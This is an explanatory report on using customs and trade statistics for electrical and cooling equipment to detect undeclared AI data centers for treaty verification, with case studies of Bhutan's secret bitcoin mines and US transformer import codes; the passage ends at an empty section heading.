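# Customs and Trade Statistics on Electrical and Cooling Equipment as Evidence of Undeclared AI Compute

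## What a large AI cluster buys and how customs records it

A large AI cluster is a building, or a group of buildings, where tens of thousands of specialized chips work together to train or run AI models. The chips draw as much electricity as a town and turn nearly all of it into heat, so the builder also has to buy transformers, switchgear, generators and cooling systems. Much of this equipment is imported, and the importer declares it to customs. Statistical offices add up the declarations and publish the totals, usually every month.

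Researchers who study how states could police agreements on AI have suggested that customs records might expose an undeclared compute build, meaning a large computing site that its owner has not disclosed to the public or to a body entitled to know about it. They write mostly about chips. Extending the idea to electrical and cooling equipment is attractive because a transformer is much harder to smuggle than a chip, but factories, hospitals and power companies buy the same transformers.

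### Proposals to watch the border

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten ways for one state to check whether another is complying with a future AI treaty in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They count customs data among the "national technical means", which a state can use without the consent of the country it suspects. Analysts would search import and export records for unexplained movements of critical hardware, equipment or raw materials. They think a surge of high-performance chips "or other critical components" into a region of concern, far beyond what the declared facilities there need, would indicate non-compliance.

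That last step is premature, because a surge is only a reason to ask who bought the goods, and there are usually several innocent explanations. The cited precedent, the US State Department's Blue Lantern program, also works differently. It checks particular arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery, so its officials start with a named buyer and a known item, which someone looking at a surge in trade statistics doesn't have.

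Wasil and colleagues list two ways a state could evade detection by customs data: "Local manufacture of chips, use of older chips". A builder using either would still have to buy electrical equipment. A cluster of domestically made chips needs a power supply too, and older chips do less work per watt, so a builder using them needs more transformers for the same amount of computing. Wasil and colleagues also say that analysts would struggle to tell components meant for authorized sites from the rest.

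Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that if a treaty obliged states to declare some or all of their data centers, information about a state's electrical infrastructure could help to check the list for omissions. They see secrecy as the obstacle. The layout of a grid is strategically valuable, and a badly designed exchange could reveal the location of every large load to the inspecting state, or show the inspected state how much the inspecting state had already worked out. Published trade statistics avoid most of this problem because the country has already made them public, but they are far less detailed than a description of the grid.

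Suppliers keep more detailed records than customs does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from the firms that build servers and racks. They reason that even a classified government program will probably have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. The same reasoning applies to the makers of large transformers and gas turbines, whose order books list their customers.

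Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to relying on the detection of secret data centers, because distributed training will let many separate sites act as one and a covert site may be hard to find in any case. Chips are also closer to the activity that a treaty would regulate, and few firms make them. Transformers are further from that activity, and their greater disadvantage is that dozens of countries have factories that make them. Scher and Thiergart still want both chips and data centers monitored. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also want both monitored, and they make the search for hidden data centers one of the goals that any verification scheme has to meet. They class satellite images and open-source information as less robust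 supplements to their main methods. Published trade statistics are open-source information, and they too are better suited to a supplementary role.

### From the grid connection to the chip

The amount of electrical and cooling equipment a cluster needs depends on how much power it draws. Analysts usually measure a cluster's size against the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and convert other chips into "H100-equivalents". One H100 draws 700 watts, as Scher and colleagues note, so 100,000 draw 70 megawatts. The processors, memory, network cards and fans in each server also draw power. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips need about 128 megawatts, close to the common estimate of about 130. Using the common estimate, a 100-megawatt cluster would hold about 77,000 H100s.

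Newer chips change the conversion from megawatts to computing capacity. *Google Omaha*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of AI data centers, puts a Nebraska site that runs on Google's own chips at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, or 119 megawatts per 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch projects that the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, or 44 megawatts per 100,000. Electrical equipment indicates how much power a site can use, but the computing capacity that power supports depends on the chips, which a transformer's customs record does not describe.

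A cluster whose servers alone draw 100 megawatts might need another 25 megawatts for cooling, conversion losses and everything else in the building, for a total of 125 megawatts at the grid connection. Transformers are rated in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit that also includes current that does no useful work. One MVA corresponds to about 0.9 to 1 megawatt of data-center load. At 0.95 megawatts per MVA, the site needs about 132 MVA of transformer capacity.

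Power arrives on a high-voltage line, with circuit breakers that can cut it off. Main transformers reduce it to a medium voltage, between 10 and 35 kilovolts, for the cables that run around the site. Three 80 MVA transformers would be enough, since two can still supply 160 MVA if the third fails. Medium-voltage switchgear, which consists of rows of steel cabinets with breakers inside, splits the supply into separate circuits. Close to the computing halls, smaller unit transformers of perhaps 2.5 MVA each reduce the voltage to the few hundred volts that the equipment inside uses. With 72 of them in groups of four, the site would still have 135 MVA if every group lost one.

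Batteries and power converters supply electricity between a grid failure and the start of the backup generators. Fifty 2.5-megawatt diesel generators cover the 125 megawatts, and ten more provide a margin. A builder who cannot get a grid connection in time may instead generate power on site, for example with five 35-megawatt gas turbines, four of which are enough.

Chillers are large refrigeration machines that cool the water carrying heat out of the building. Removing 100 megawatts of heat takes 25 chillers of four megawatts each, or 30 with spares. In a cool climate, or with chips that tolerate warm water, the builder can use fewer or none. Where liquid runs directly to the chips, the site also needs coolant distribution units (CDUs), cabinets of pumps and heat exchangers that circulate the liquid and pass its heat to the building's water loop. If the liquid carries 80 megawatts of the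 heat and each CDU handles one megawatt, the site needs 80 CDUs, or 100 with spares.

The table lists these numbers with the six-digit customs code for each item. The numbers follow from the assumptions just given, but real sites differ in voltage, unit size and number of spares.

| Equipment for 100 MW of servers | Number | Rating of each | Installed total | Customs code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main transformers | 3 | 80 MVA | 240 MVA | 8504.23 |
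| High-voltage circuit breakers | 6 | set by line voltage | n/a | 8535.29 |
| Medium-voltage switchgear panels | about 85 | set by circuit | n/a | 8537.20 |
| Unit transformers | 72 | 2.5 MVA | 180 MVA | 8504.22 (liquid-filled) or 8504.34 (dry) |
| Diesel generators | 60 | 2.5 MW (3.1 MVA) | 150 MW (188 MVA) | 8502.13 |
| Gas turbines, for on-site power | 5 | 35 MW | 175 MW | 8411.82, or 8502.39 as complete generating sets |
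| Chillers | 30 | 4 MW of cooling | 120 MW | usually 8418.69 |
| CDUs | 100 | 1 MW of heat | 100 MW | none of their own |

The transformers total 420 MVA for a load of 132 MVA because power passes through two of them in turn before it reaches a server, and because the total includes spares. Treating imported MVA as load would therefore overestimate the site's load about threefold. The table omits the converters between the batteries and the servers because their customs code, 8504.40, also covers phone and laptop chargers, and a data center's converters would be undetectable in that total.

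Epoch AI already estimates a site's size from its equipment, using a model that converts the cooling plant visible in satellite images into megawatts. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds sites through news, satellite imagery and its own earlier research, then works out their details from images, permits and company disclosures. Import records would add a count of equipment that is still on its way.

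### One transformer at the border

Suppose that one of the 80 MVA transformers comes from a factory in South Korea, weighs 100 tonnes and costs two million dollars (the figures are illustrative). The exporter files a declaration with Korean customs. The buyer, or more often a broker acting for the buyer, files another in the country of arrival. The import declaration lists the importer, the port, a short description of the goods, and their code, value, net weight and number of units. It also lists the country of origin (where the factory is) and the country of dispatch. These differ if a dealer in a third country supplied the transformer from stock.

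The code comes from the Harmonized System (HS), a list of goods that the World Customs Organization maintains and nearly every trading country uses. Each pair of digits narrows the category. Chapter 85 is electrical machinery, heading 8504 is transformers, static converters and inductors, and subheading 8504.23 is liquid-filled transformers rated above 10,000 kVA (10 MVA). The first six digits mean the same thing everywhere. A country may add more to make a national tariff line of eight or ten digits, as the United States does to sort large transformers into size bands. The European Union doesn't subdivide 8504.23, so in its figures the 80 MVA transformer falls under the same code as an 11 MVA transformer for a factory.

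At the end of the month, the statistical office adds the transformer to any other imports from South Korea under the same code. The published row of aggregate trade statistics lists the code, partner country, month, number of items (one), weight (100,000 kilograms) and value (two million dollars). It omits the importer's name and any clue to the site. Dividing the value or weight by the number of items still gives a unit value or an average weight, and 100 tonnes is far too heavy for an 11 MVA transformer. If no other large transformer arrived from South Korea that month, the row is effectively an anonymous record of a single purchase. Some governments withhold such rows to protect the trader.

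A shipment-level record covers one consignment and may list details that trade totals omit, such as the shipper, the buyer, the goods, the weight and the port. The customs authority always has this record, but outsiders can get such records only for some countries, from ship manifests that the state releases or from firms that sell declaration data. The buyer on the record may be a building contractor, a freight forwarder or a newly founded company.

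How much detail an investigator can see depends on their access to customs records. A government that suspects a cluster is being built on its own territory can read the individual declarations. A foreign government or a journalist usually has only the totals, and can at best compare them with the exporting country's reported exports, a method known as mirror statistics. Wasil and colleagues write of a surge into a particular region, but most outsiders can trace the goods only as far as the importing country.

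### The build against the baseline

Whether a purchase stands out depends on the country's other imports of the same product. Let the baseline, *B*, be the number of items the country would record importing in a year without the build, and let *s* be the standard deviation of its annual imports in past years. If the build adds *P* items in a year, it raises imports by a fraction *P/B*, or by *P/s* standard deviations. Detection depends mainly on *P/s*, which compares the purchase with normal year-to-year variation.

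If a small country imports four large transformers in an ordinary year, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the cluster's three main transformers raise its imports by 75 percent. That is two standard deviations, and an attentive analyst would at least ask about them. In a country that imports 400 a year with a standard deviation of 40, the same three transformers raise imports by 0.75 percent, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. An increase of two standard deviations there would require 80 extra transformers in one year, enough for about 27 such clusters.

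Even a two-swing threshold produces false alarms when an analyst watches many series at once. Seven product lines in 100 countries make 700 series. If their yearly figures followed a normal distribution, about 16 would exceed the threshold by chance each year. The real number of false alarms is probably higher, because large transformers arrive in irregular batches, for one power station or one substation program at a time. A builder can also easily shrink *P* by spreading deliveries over two years or buying equipment already in the country.

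A rise in several import lines together is better evidence of a cluster than a rise in one. A hydroelectric dam needs main transformers and switchgear but is unlikely to need sixty diesel generators and thirty large chillers, whereas a cluster needs most of the equipment in the table within a year or two. However, an airport or a semiconductor plant also needs most of that equipment. A construction boom raises all the lines at once, so an analyst who multiplied the odds as though the lines were independent would be far too confident.

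### Why look at transformers when the target is chips

Equipment records are most useful where investigators cannot trace the chips themselves. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. If each drew as much power as an H100 in its server, a million chips in use would need about 1,300 megawatts and thirteen times the equipment in the table. Nobody knows whether the missing chips are together or spread across thousands of small rooms, but if they are together, somebody had to buy transformers to power them.

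An importer has little reason to lie to customs about a large transformer. Outside the countries under sanctions, its sale is ordinary business, so the importer can declare it truthfully and expect nobody to ask what it is for. Export controls give the buyer of an AI chip a motive to disguise it, and a chip on its circuit board fits in a suitcase, while a large transformer has to travel by ship and heavy trailer.

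Buyers of this equipment are usually not asked what it is for, because data centers are only one of many kinds of customer with a large, steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US Energy Information Administration count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with an estimated 10,275 megawatts in total and up to 500 megawatts at a single site. Scher and colleagues compare the power lines of a large data center with those of aluminum smelters and desalination plants, and suggest inspecting all aluminum smelters in case someone has secretly converted one into a data center. Such a conversion would be close to the worst case for trade data, because the smelter's main transformers may have been imported decades ago and declared accurately, and the new owner might import little beyond chips and cooling. Wasil and colleagues list a similar way to evade energy monitoring, which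 is to put the data center inside a power plant.

Local manufacture is an acknowledged way to evade detection for chips, and it works even better for transformers, because many countries can make a 2.5 MVA transformer but very few can make an advanced AI chip. A country that also makes its own large transformers could supply all of a cluster's transformers without any of them appearing in any country's import statistics.

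### Where the search fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: controlling newly made chips, preventing violations at monitored sites, and finding hidden capacity. They argue that as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden capacity fails first. By their account, satellites reliably detect sites down to about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents at roughly one kilowatt each.

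The limit comes from the cooling. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of only about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above about 200,000 square feet (roughly 19,000 square meters) have a cooling tower, against 3 percent of smaller ones. A one-megawatt site uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices. A 0.1-megawatt installation fits into a 12-meter container.

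The 10-megawatt figure is uncertain because it rests on one open-source classifier of satellite images. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. The sample included none between those sizes, so it does not show where in that range the method starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better tools.

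Clusters too small to find by satellite are also hard to find in import records. Scaled down from the table, a 10-megawatt cluster needs only two main transformers of 15 MVA, eight unit transformers, six diesel generators and three chillers. If the local medium-voltage network can carry the load, it doesn't need the main transformers either. Even in the small country of the earlier example, two transformers amount to only 1.3 normal swings. Smaller purchases also have more innocent explanations. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and there are millions of mid-size commercial customers with comparable loads. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, but 16 H100s in their servers draw only about 20 kilowatts, which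 rarely requires importing a transformer.

Deliberate concealment increases the size of cluster that satellites can miss. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could be hidden successfully, though they think the upper end would be difficult and call the whole range very uncertain. The 100-megawatt cluster in the table falls within this range. Wasil and colleagues mention two ways to hide such a site from above: building it underground and pumping its heat into a large body of water. The water might make the thirty chillers unnecessary, but the site would still need its main transformers, which would have to be imported unless the country makes its own or has some to spare.

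## Bhutan's undisclosed bitcoin mines, 2020–2023

If trade statistics can expose a hidden computing site anywhere, they should be able to in a country as small as Bhutan, which has about 800,000 people. For several years its government mined bitcoin without telling the public. The mines belonged to Druk Holding and Investments (DHI), the state holding company that the crown founded in 2007. A bitcoin mine houses specialized computers that guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and its owner earns coins when a guess is right. These computers are no use for training AI, but they arrive by the thousand, run around the clock and draw many megawatts, so their effect on import and electricity statistics resembles that of an AI cluster.

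### A 130-fold rise in one import line

According to customs figures Forbes published at the end of April 2023, Bhutan imported $1.1 million of computer chips in 2020, $51 million in 2021 and $142 million in 2022. In *Tiny Bhutan may already be a massive Bitcoin whale*, Hoffman put the 2022 purchases at 10 percent of the country's imports and 15 percent of the government's annual budget.

"Chips" is a loose description of these imports. Bhutanese newspapers, working from the customs releases, wrote of "processing units", the wording of HS code 8471.50. That code covers whole computing units, including many servers, so a shipment of AI servers could have been recorded under the same code.

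Local reports of the 2022 figures roughly agree with Forbes. Business Bhutan, a newspaper, reported imports of processing units worth 2.5 billion ngultrum (Nu) in the first quarter and Nu 5.2 billion in the second. A later article, Business Bhutan's *Import surge drives up nine-month trade deficit to Nu 13.7bn*, gives Nu 4.9 billion for the first nine months, which is impossible if the earlier figures are right. The article also gives the same total for all imports for both the nine months and the third quarter alone, so the Nu 4.9 billion is probably a third-quarter figure too. The three quarters then total Nu 12.6 billion, or $158 million at the mid-2022 exchange rate, which exceeds Forbes's figure for the full year. If the Nu 5.2 billion was a running total for the half-year, the sum is $126 million, which leaves room for fourth-quarter imports within Forbes's figure.

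According to the trade-data site OEC, Bhutan imported $149 million of computers in 2022, in a wider category that includes laptops. Computers were the country's largest import that year, and $138 million of them came from China. OEC's figures imply that China supplied about $84 million in 2021, well above Forbes's $51 million. Laptops may account for part of the gap, and Bhutan may have counted machines that left China late in 2021 as 2022 imports. The rise from 2021 to 2022 is therefore less certain than the jump from almost nothing in 2020.

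Bhutan's central bank, the Royal Monetary Authority, also recorded the rise. According to Business Bhutan's *Trade deficit increased by more than three folds*, the bank's annual report for 2022 shows goods imports growing by 58.9 percent to Nu 104.1 billion in the fiscal year 2021–22. Forbes's $142 million, or about Nu 11.3 billion, is roughly a tenth of this total too, although the two figures cover different twelve-month periods. Business Bhutan's *Trade deficit with India stood at Nu 28.7bn* reports that the share of imports from countries other than India rose from 14.5 to 23.2 percent. Imports from those countries therefore grew by nearly Nu 15 billion, an increase large enough to see without product codes.

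According to the article, the central bank attributed the widening deficit with India to machinery such as processing and storage units "for special projects". But OEC traces nearly all the computers to China. Bhutan is landlocked, so perhaps some of the purchases went through Indian dealers.

### How the mines came to light

The inquiry began with the bankruptcy filings of Celsius and BlockFi, two companies that took deposits and made loans in cryptocurrency and failed in 2022. A few months after its collapse, Celsius published more than 14,000 pages of customer information. They listed dozens of transactions between April and June 2022 by DHI and an account called "Druk Project Fund", according to *Bhutan's Sovereign Fund Defaulted on BlockFi Debt, According to Report* (24/7 Wall St., 2023). Blockworks (2023) attributed everything then known about DHI's crypto dealings to court documents,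 though later accounts sometimes call these records leaks.

That was in mid-April 2023. Forbes then sent Bhutanese officials questions about a mining scheme, and within days a government representative confirmed it to a local newspaper, The Bhutanese. Forbes's article followed, with the import figures and the recollections of people who knew about the plans. The trade data corroborated a story that reporters already had and gave the first public indication of the scheme's size, which neither the filings nor the government had supplied.

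Finding the mines took another seven months. In November 2023 Forbes published four locations, which it had identified from informants and satellite images from Planet Labs, Satellite Vu and Google Earth, according to Business Insider's *Remote mountain Kingdom of Bhutan is operating secret, state-owned Bitcoin mining facilities* (2023). ForkLog's *Forbes reveals the locations of Bhutan's bitcoin farms* lists them: one near the Dochula Pass, one near the town of Trongsa, one beside a high school in the Dagana district, and the largest on land meant for Education City, a billion-dollar university project that the government abandoned in 2014. DHI confirmed that it had mines but declined to discuss their locations.

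The import figures had been public for most of this time. Annual editions of the Ministry of Finance's *Bhutan Trade Statistics* are available back to 2005, and the customs service released provisional figures every quarter. Business Bhutan's article on the first half of 2022 uses an exchange rate from about July 2022, which suggests it appeared nine months before Forbes's story. According to ForkLog, work at Education City began around December 2021, and the Dochula Pass mine was not finished until the end of 2022. Anyone who followed up the mid-2022 figures could have asked about the imports while construction was still under way.

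Nobody did so in print. Business Bhutan listed the processing units with diesel and petrol as a reason for the trade deficit. By the end of the year, economists were telling the paper that the government, which had already restricted vehicle imports, should limit non-essential imports. They were discussing the relevant trade table, but they treated its largest new item as a balance-of-payments problem.

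An analyst could have learned from published trade totals that Bhutan had bought far more computers than its offices and schools could use, and that nearly all of them came from one country. The computers also seem to have stayed in Bhutan, since OEC puts the country's computer exports to Singapore, the main destination for such exports, at only $118,000 in 2022. But a government data center or a private hosting business would have produced the same import figures.

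The row also lagged behind the mining. The government said it began mining when bitcoin cost about $5,000, which fits April 2019 and, briefly, March 2020. Yusuf (2026) writes in *Gambling to develop* that DHI invested in mining hardware from 2019 and mined from 2020. Hoffman gives 2017, which fits neither account. Blockworks dated the first coins in DHI's known accounts to February 2021 and traced them to AntPool, a group of miners who share their earnings. Whichever date is right, a pilot project was running while customs recorded only $1.1 million of processing units a year. At roughly $2,000 each, that would buy about 550 mining machines, or fewer if some of the money went on ordinary computers.

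### Dollars and megawatts

The import values are a poor guide to how much power the mines could use, because the price of mining machines rose and fell with the price of bitcoin. The $193 million that Bhutan spent in 2021 and 2022 would have bought about 64,000 machines at $3,000 each, or 19,000 at $10,000 each. A machine of that generation drew a little over three kilowatts, so the total would have been between 63 and some 210 megawatts. FullyCrypto's description of "tens of thousands of machines" fits almost all of that range.

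Processing units made up only 3.7 percent of Bhutan's imports in 2023, according to Bank of Scotland's *Bhutan*, or about $50 million if total imports stayed near their 2022 level. Yet in July 2023 Bitdeer, a Singapore mining company in partnership with DHI, finished a mine at Gedu that ForkLog estimates from satellite images at perhaps 100 megawatts. Cheaper machines may explain the low import share, or Bitdeer may have declared some of its equipment under another code.

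AI hardware costs far more per megawatt than bitcoin-mining machines. At perhaps $30,000 each, the 77,000 H100s in a 100-megawatt cluster would cost $2.3 billion, well above Bhutan's total imports in 2022. If the importer declared them truthfully, the chips would add 7 to 25 times as much to recorded import value per megawatt as the mining machines did.

### Transformers, power lines and electricity

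The electrical equipment is much harder to find in the trade record. Business Bhutan's articles on the leading imports of 2022 mention fuel and processing units but no transformers, so any rise in transformer imports was too small to make the news. Yusuf estimates that spending on the mines had reached $539 million by the middle of 2023, including more than $200 million on chips by 2022. The rest went on "IT and transmission equipment", which Yusuf doesn't break down further, and some of it may have paid for work inside Bhutan.

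A modest transformer bill is consistent with the earlier example, whose three main transformers would cost $6 million at an illustrative $2 million each, or 0.4 percent of Bhutan's 2022 imports. Bhutan also builds dams, which need very large transformers. Punatsangchhu-II, a 1,020-megawatt hydropower plant then under construction, needs more than 1,000 MVA of transformers to send out its power, compared with 240 MVA for the main transformers in the example. Anyone who saw a large transformer arrive in Bhutan would therefore assume, usually correctly, that it was for a dam.

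The mines needed less electrical and cooling equipment than an AI cluster would. A bitcoin mine loses little by shutting down for an hour, so it can do without most of the backup diesel generators and batteries, and it can often use fans instead of chillers. At Education City, the abandoned project had left roads, bridges, a water supply and power lines, so DHI did not have to import materials or equipment for them.

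Electrical equipment was more useful as evidence once Forbes began searching for the sites. Rugged terrain hides the Education City mine from the nearby road, and according to ForkLog, only the transformers and power lines revealed it.

Bhutan's electricity trade is weak evidence of mining. The country sells hydropower to India in the wet season and buys some back in winter, when the rivers are low. ForkLog blames mining for turning Bhutan into a net importer. A mine uses power that the country could otherwise export, but so does any new factory, and a dry year also reduces net exports. Hydropower exports fell by 9.4 percent in the fiscal year 2021–22, which the central bank attributed to poor river flows and months of repairs at the Tala and Chukha plants. BBS's *Bhutan's imports three times more than exports in Q1 2023* (2023) reports more than Nu 1.5 billion of electricity imports for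 January to March 2023. Mines were certainly running that winter, but the figure does not separate their consumption from that of other users.

### The same purchase in a larger country

The 2022 purchases were about 128 times the baseline. Bhutan had closed its borders for the pandemic in 2020 and may have bought fewer computers than usual, which would make the baseline too low. But even if imports in a normal year were five times the baseline, the 2022 purchases would still have been about 25 times as large as a normal year's.

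Several other conditions helped make the mines visible in trade statistics. Bhutan makes no computers, so it had to import every machine. Mining hardware was legal to buy and sell, and whoever filed the declarations evidently saw no reason to disguise it, even though the government was keeping the mines secret. Because China supplied almost all of the hardware, the same shipments should also appear in China's export statistics, which Bhutan could not have altered.

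Few of these conditions would hold in a larger economy. The table compares the $142 million with approximate goods imports in 2022.

| Economy | Goods imports, 2022 | $142 million as a share | Purchase that would equal a tenth of imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhutan | $1.4 billion | 10 percent | $140 million |
| Malaysia (mid-sized) | about $300 billion | 0.05 percent | $30 billion |
| United States (large) | about $3.3 trillion | 0.004 percent | $330 billion |

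Counting only computer imports makes a purchase like Bhutan's easier to detect, but not easy enough in larger economies. The United States imported roughly $100 billion of computers in 2022, so Bhutan's $142 million of purchases that year would have equaled about half a day of US imports. If a mid-sized country imports $4 billion of computers a year, with a standard deviation of 10 percent, an extra $142 million is about a third of a standard deviation. An analyst studying that country would need the buyers' names to detect the purchase, unless it were far larger.

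A government that wants to hide a large AI cluster would probably not choose a country as small as Bhutan, which had about 2,500 megawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and runs short of power every winter. Bhutan's partners could still hide a smaller one there, so the import line would be worth watching.

Trade data from a small statistical office need careful checking, because one mistake can create a false surge. The top-ten table in *Bhutan Trade Statistics 2026* (2026), from Bhutan's Department of Revenue and Customs, lists imports of processing units at Nu 45.2 billion for the first quarter of 2026. That is about four times the purchases for all of 2022 and more than the Nu 34.9 billion the same release gives for all goods imports. The decimal point is apparently off by two places, since Nu 452 million would fit the item's position at the bottom of the table, just below rice at Nu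 603 million. A program that scanned the world's customs tables for undeclared compute would have ranked Bhutan first that quarter because of this apparent error.

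## United States imports of large power transformers

Unlike Bhutan, the United States has a very large baseline of transformer imports, because its grid serves about 340 million people and it already has many publicly known large data centers. But its customs schedule divides large transformers more finely than the European Union's, and its government has studied where the country's large transformers come from. The US figures therefore show how far detailed codes can make up for a large baseline.

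### Codes based on capacity and codes based on voltage

In a liquid-filled transformer, oil or a similar fluid insulates the windings and carries away their heat. The HS classifies these transformers by the load they can carry, with boundaries at 650 kVA and 10,000 kVA. Dry transformers, which rely on air and solid insulation, have their own codes and lower boundaries. The US ten-digit codes are used only for statistics. The table lists the 2026 divisions from the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Electrical Machinery and Equipment and Parts Thereof*, a chapter of the US tariff, and shows where the 100-megawatt cluster's equipment falls.

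| HS code | What it covers | US ten-digit divisions | Equipment of the 100 MW cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8504.21 | Liquid-filled transformers up to 650 kVA | Boundaries at 50, 100 and 500 kVA | None |
| 8504.22 | Liquid-filled, over 650 and up to 10,000 kVA | Up to 2,500 kVA (.0040); over 2,500 kVA (.0080) | 72 unit transformers of 2,500 kVA, under .0040 |
| 8504.23 | Liquid-filled, over 10,000 kVA | Up to 59,999 kVA (.0041); 60,000 to 100,000 kVA (.0045); over 100,000 kVA (.0080) | 3 main transformers of 80,000 kVA, under .0045 |
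| 8504.31 | Dry transformers up to 1 kVA | Several small classes | None |
| 8504.32 | Dry, over 1 and up to 16 kVA | None | None |
| 8504.33 | Dry, over 16 and up to 500 kVA | Boundary at 50 kVA | None |
| 8504.34 | Dry, over 500 kVA | None | The 72 unit transformers, if dry |
| 8535.21 | Circuit breakers over 1 kV and under 72.5 kV | None | None bought separately |
| 8535.29 | Circuit breakers of 72.5 kV or more | Boundary at 345 kV | 6 high-voltage breakers |
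| 8537.10 | Switchgear panels up to 1 kV | By type of panel | Low-voltage switchboards |
| 8537.20 | Switchgear panels over 1 kV | Switchgear (.0020); other (.0040) | About 85 medium-voltage panels |

The ten-digit codes help most with the main transformers. An 80 MVA unit falls in the 60 to 100 MVA band, and three transformers in that band have a combined rating of 180 to 300 MVA. An analyst with only the six-digit code would know just that the total was above 30 MVA.

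The United States also used the 60 MVA boundary in 2012, when it imposed antidumping duties on South Korean transformers at or above that capacity. These duties penalize sales at unfairly low prices. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Large Power Transformers from South Korea* (2024) is the second review of the duties.

The tariff codes have no further size boundaries above 100 MVA. A 101 MVA transformer has the same code as a 1,000 MVA one for a nuclear power station, so ten units could total anywhere from about 1,000 to 10,000 MVA. The highest boundary is 500 kVA for dry transformers and 1,000 kVA for diesel generating sets, so the cluster's sixty 3.1 MVA generators share a code with a 1.1 MVA set at a hospital.

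Small design changes can also move equipment between codes. The cluster's unit transformers are rated at 2,500 kVA, the top of their code's band. If the designer chose 2,600 kVA units, all 72 would move to the next code. Dry units would move to 8504.34.

Switchgear codes don't indicate capacity. A medium-voltage panel for 600 amps has the same code as one for 3,000 amps, which can carry five times the power. Breaker codes are slightly more useful because a breaker for 345 kV or more must be going to a major transmission line, but power companies buy most of those breakers.

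### Sites that need nothing above 10,000 kVA

A builder can equip a 100-megawatt site without importing anything under 8504.23 and without deceiving anyone. If the power company delivers electricity at 34.5 kV, it will usually own the main transformers, and the builder buys only the small ones. The site's 132 MVA corresponds to about 2,200 amps at that voltage, which four 600-amp circuits can carry, or five with a spare. The power company may have to import large transformers for its substation, but those purchases would not look suspicious. If the substation already has enough spare capacity, the power company imports nothing.

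A builder who takes power at a higher voltage could still avoid the code for large transformers by using units of exactly 10,000 kVA, which count as 8504.22. Fifteen would carry the load with one in reserve. They would cost more and take up more space than three 80 MVA units, and the manufacturer might find the order odd, but they would not stand out in the trade totals for mid-sized transformers.

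A campus that draws a gigawatt will almost certainly connect at transmission voltage, with large transformers on the site or next to it. At 34.5 kV it would need about 17,600 amps, or thirty 600-amp circuits.

### How much of the supply is foreign

Detection also depends on what share of its transformers a country imports. In 2020 the Commerce Department investigated US transformer imports under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the president to restrict imports that threaten national security. The resulting report, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Effect of Imports of Transformers and Transformer Components* (2021), drew on a survey of 87 companies. It found that imports met more than 80 percent of US demand for large power transformers, but less than a quarter of demand for smaller liquid-filled ones. Only six companies made large power transformers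 in the United States.

The report's summary does not define "large" by capacity. A 2012 Energy Department study that it cites sets the threshold at 100 MVA, US duties on Korean transformers start at 60 MVA, and the highest-capacity HS code, 8504.23, covers everything above 10 MVA. An 80 MVA transformer is therefore large under the last two definitions but not the first, and the 80 percent share does not necessarily apply to everything under 8504.23.

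Most of the recent estimates come from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Transformers Magazine's *US Faces 30 % transformer shortfall in 2025* reports the firm's projection that imports would meet 80 percent of US demand for power transformers in 2025. The Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026) gives import shares of about 80 percent for large power transformers and 50 percent for distribution transformers, the smaller units that reduce voltage for local users. It also cites Wood Mackenzie, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other.

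The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* puts the imported share of distribution transformers at only 25 to 30 percent. Part of the gap may come from the unit of measurement, because cheap pole-mounted units make up a larger share of a count than of a total by value. Neither estimate isolates transformers of around 2.5 MVA, the size data centers buy in large numbers.

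If these shares apply to data centers, the main transformers will probably be imports, while the unit transformers may well come from a US factory. This makes import records less useful to an investigator, because the builder nearly always buys the unit transformers but the power company may own the main ones.

A US-made transformer may have a foreign core, the stack of thin steel sheets around which the manufacturer winds the coils. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that imports of cores rose from $22 million in 2015 to $167 million in 2019, nearly all of them from Canada and Mexico. According to EE Power's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows*, core imports passed $40 million a month in 2025. Customs records cores as transformer parts, under 8504.90.96, and the codes for parts have no capacity bands. If a hidden cluster used US-assembled transformers, the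 import record might show their cores but not the transformers' capacity.

Mexico was the largest supplier between July 2025 and July 2026, with 34 percent of import value, according to the Climate Leadership Council. That figure covers liquid-filled and dry transformers of all sizes, so the ranking for large units could differ. South Korea specializes in large units. The Asia Business Daily's *Ultra-High Voltage Transformer Exports to U.S. Surpass 1 Trillion Won* reports that South Korean sales of these units to the United States would pass a trillion won, or about $700 million, for the first time in 2025.

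### Shortages and waiting times

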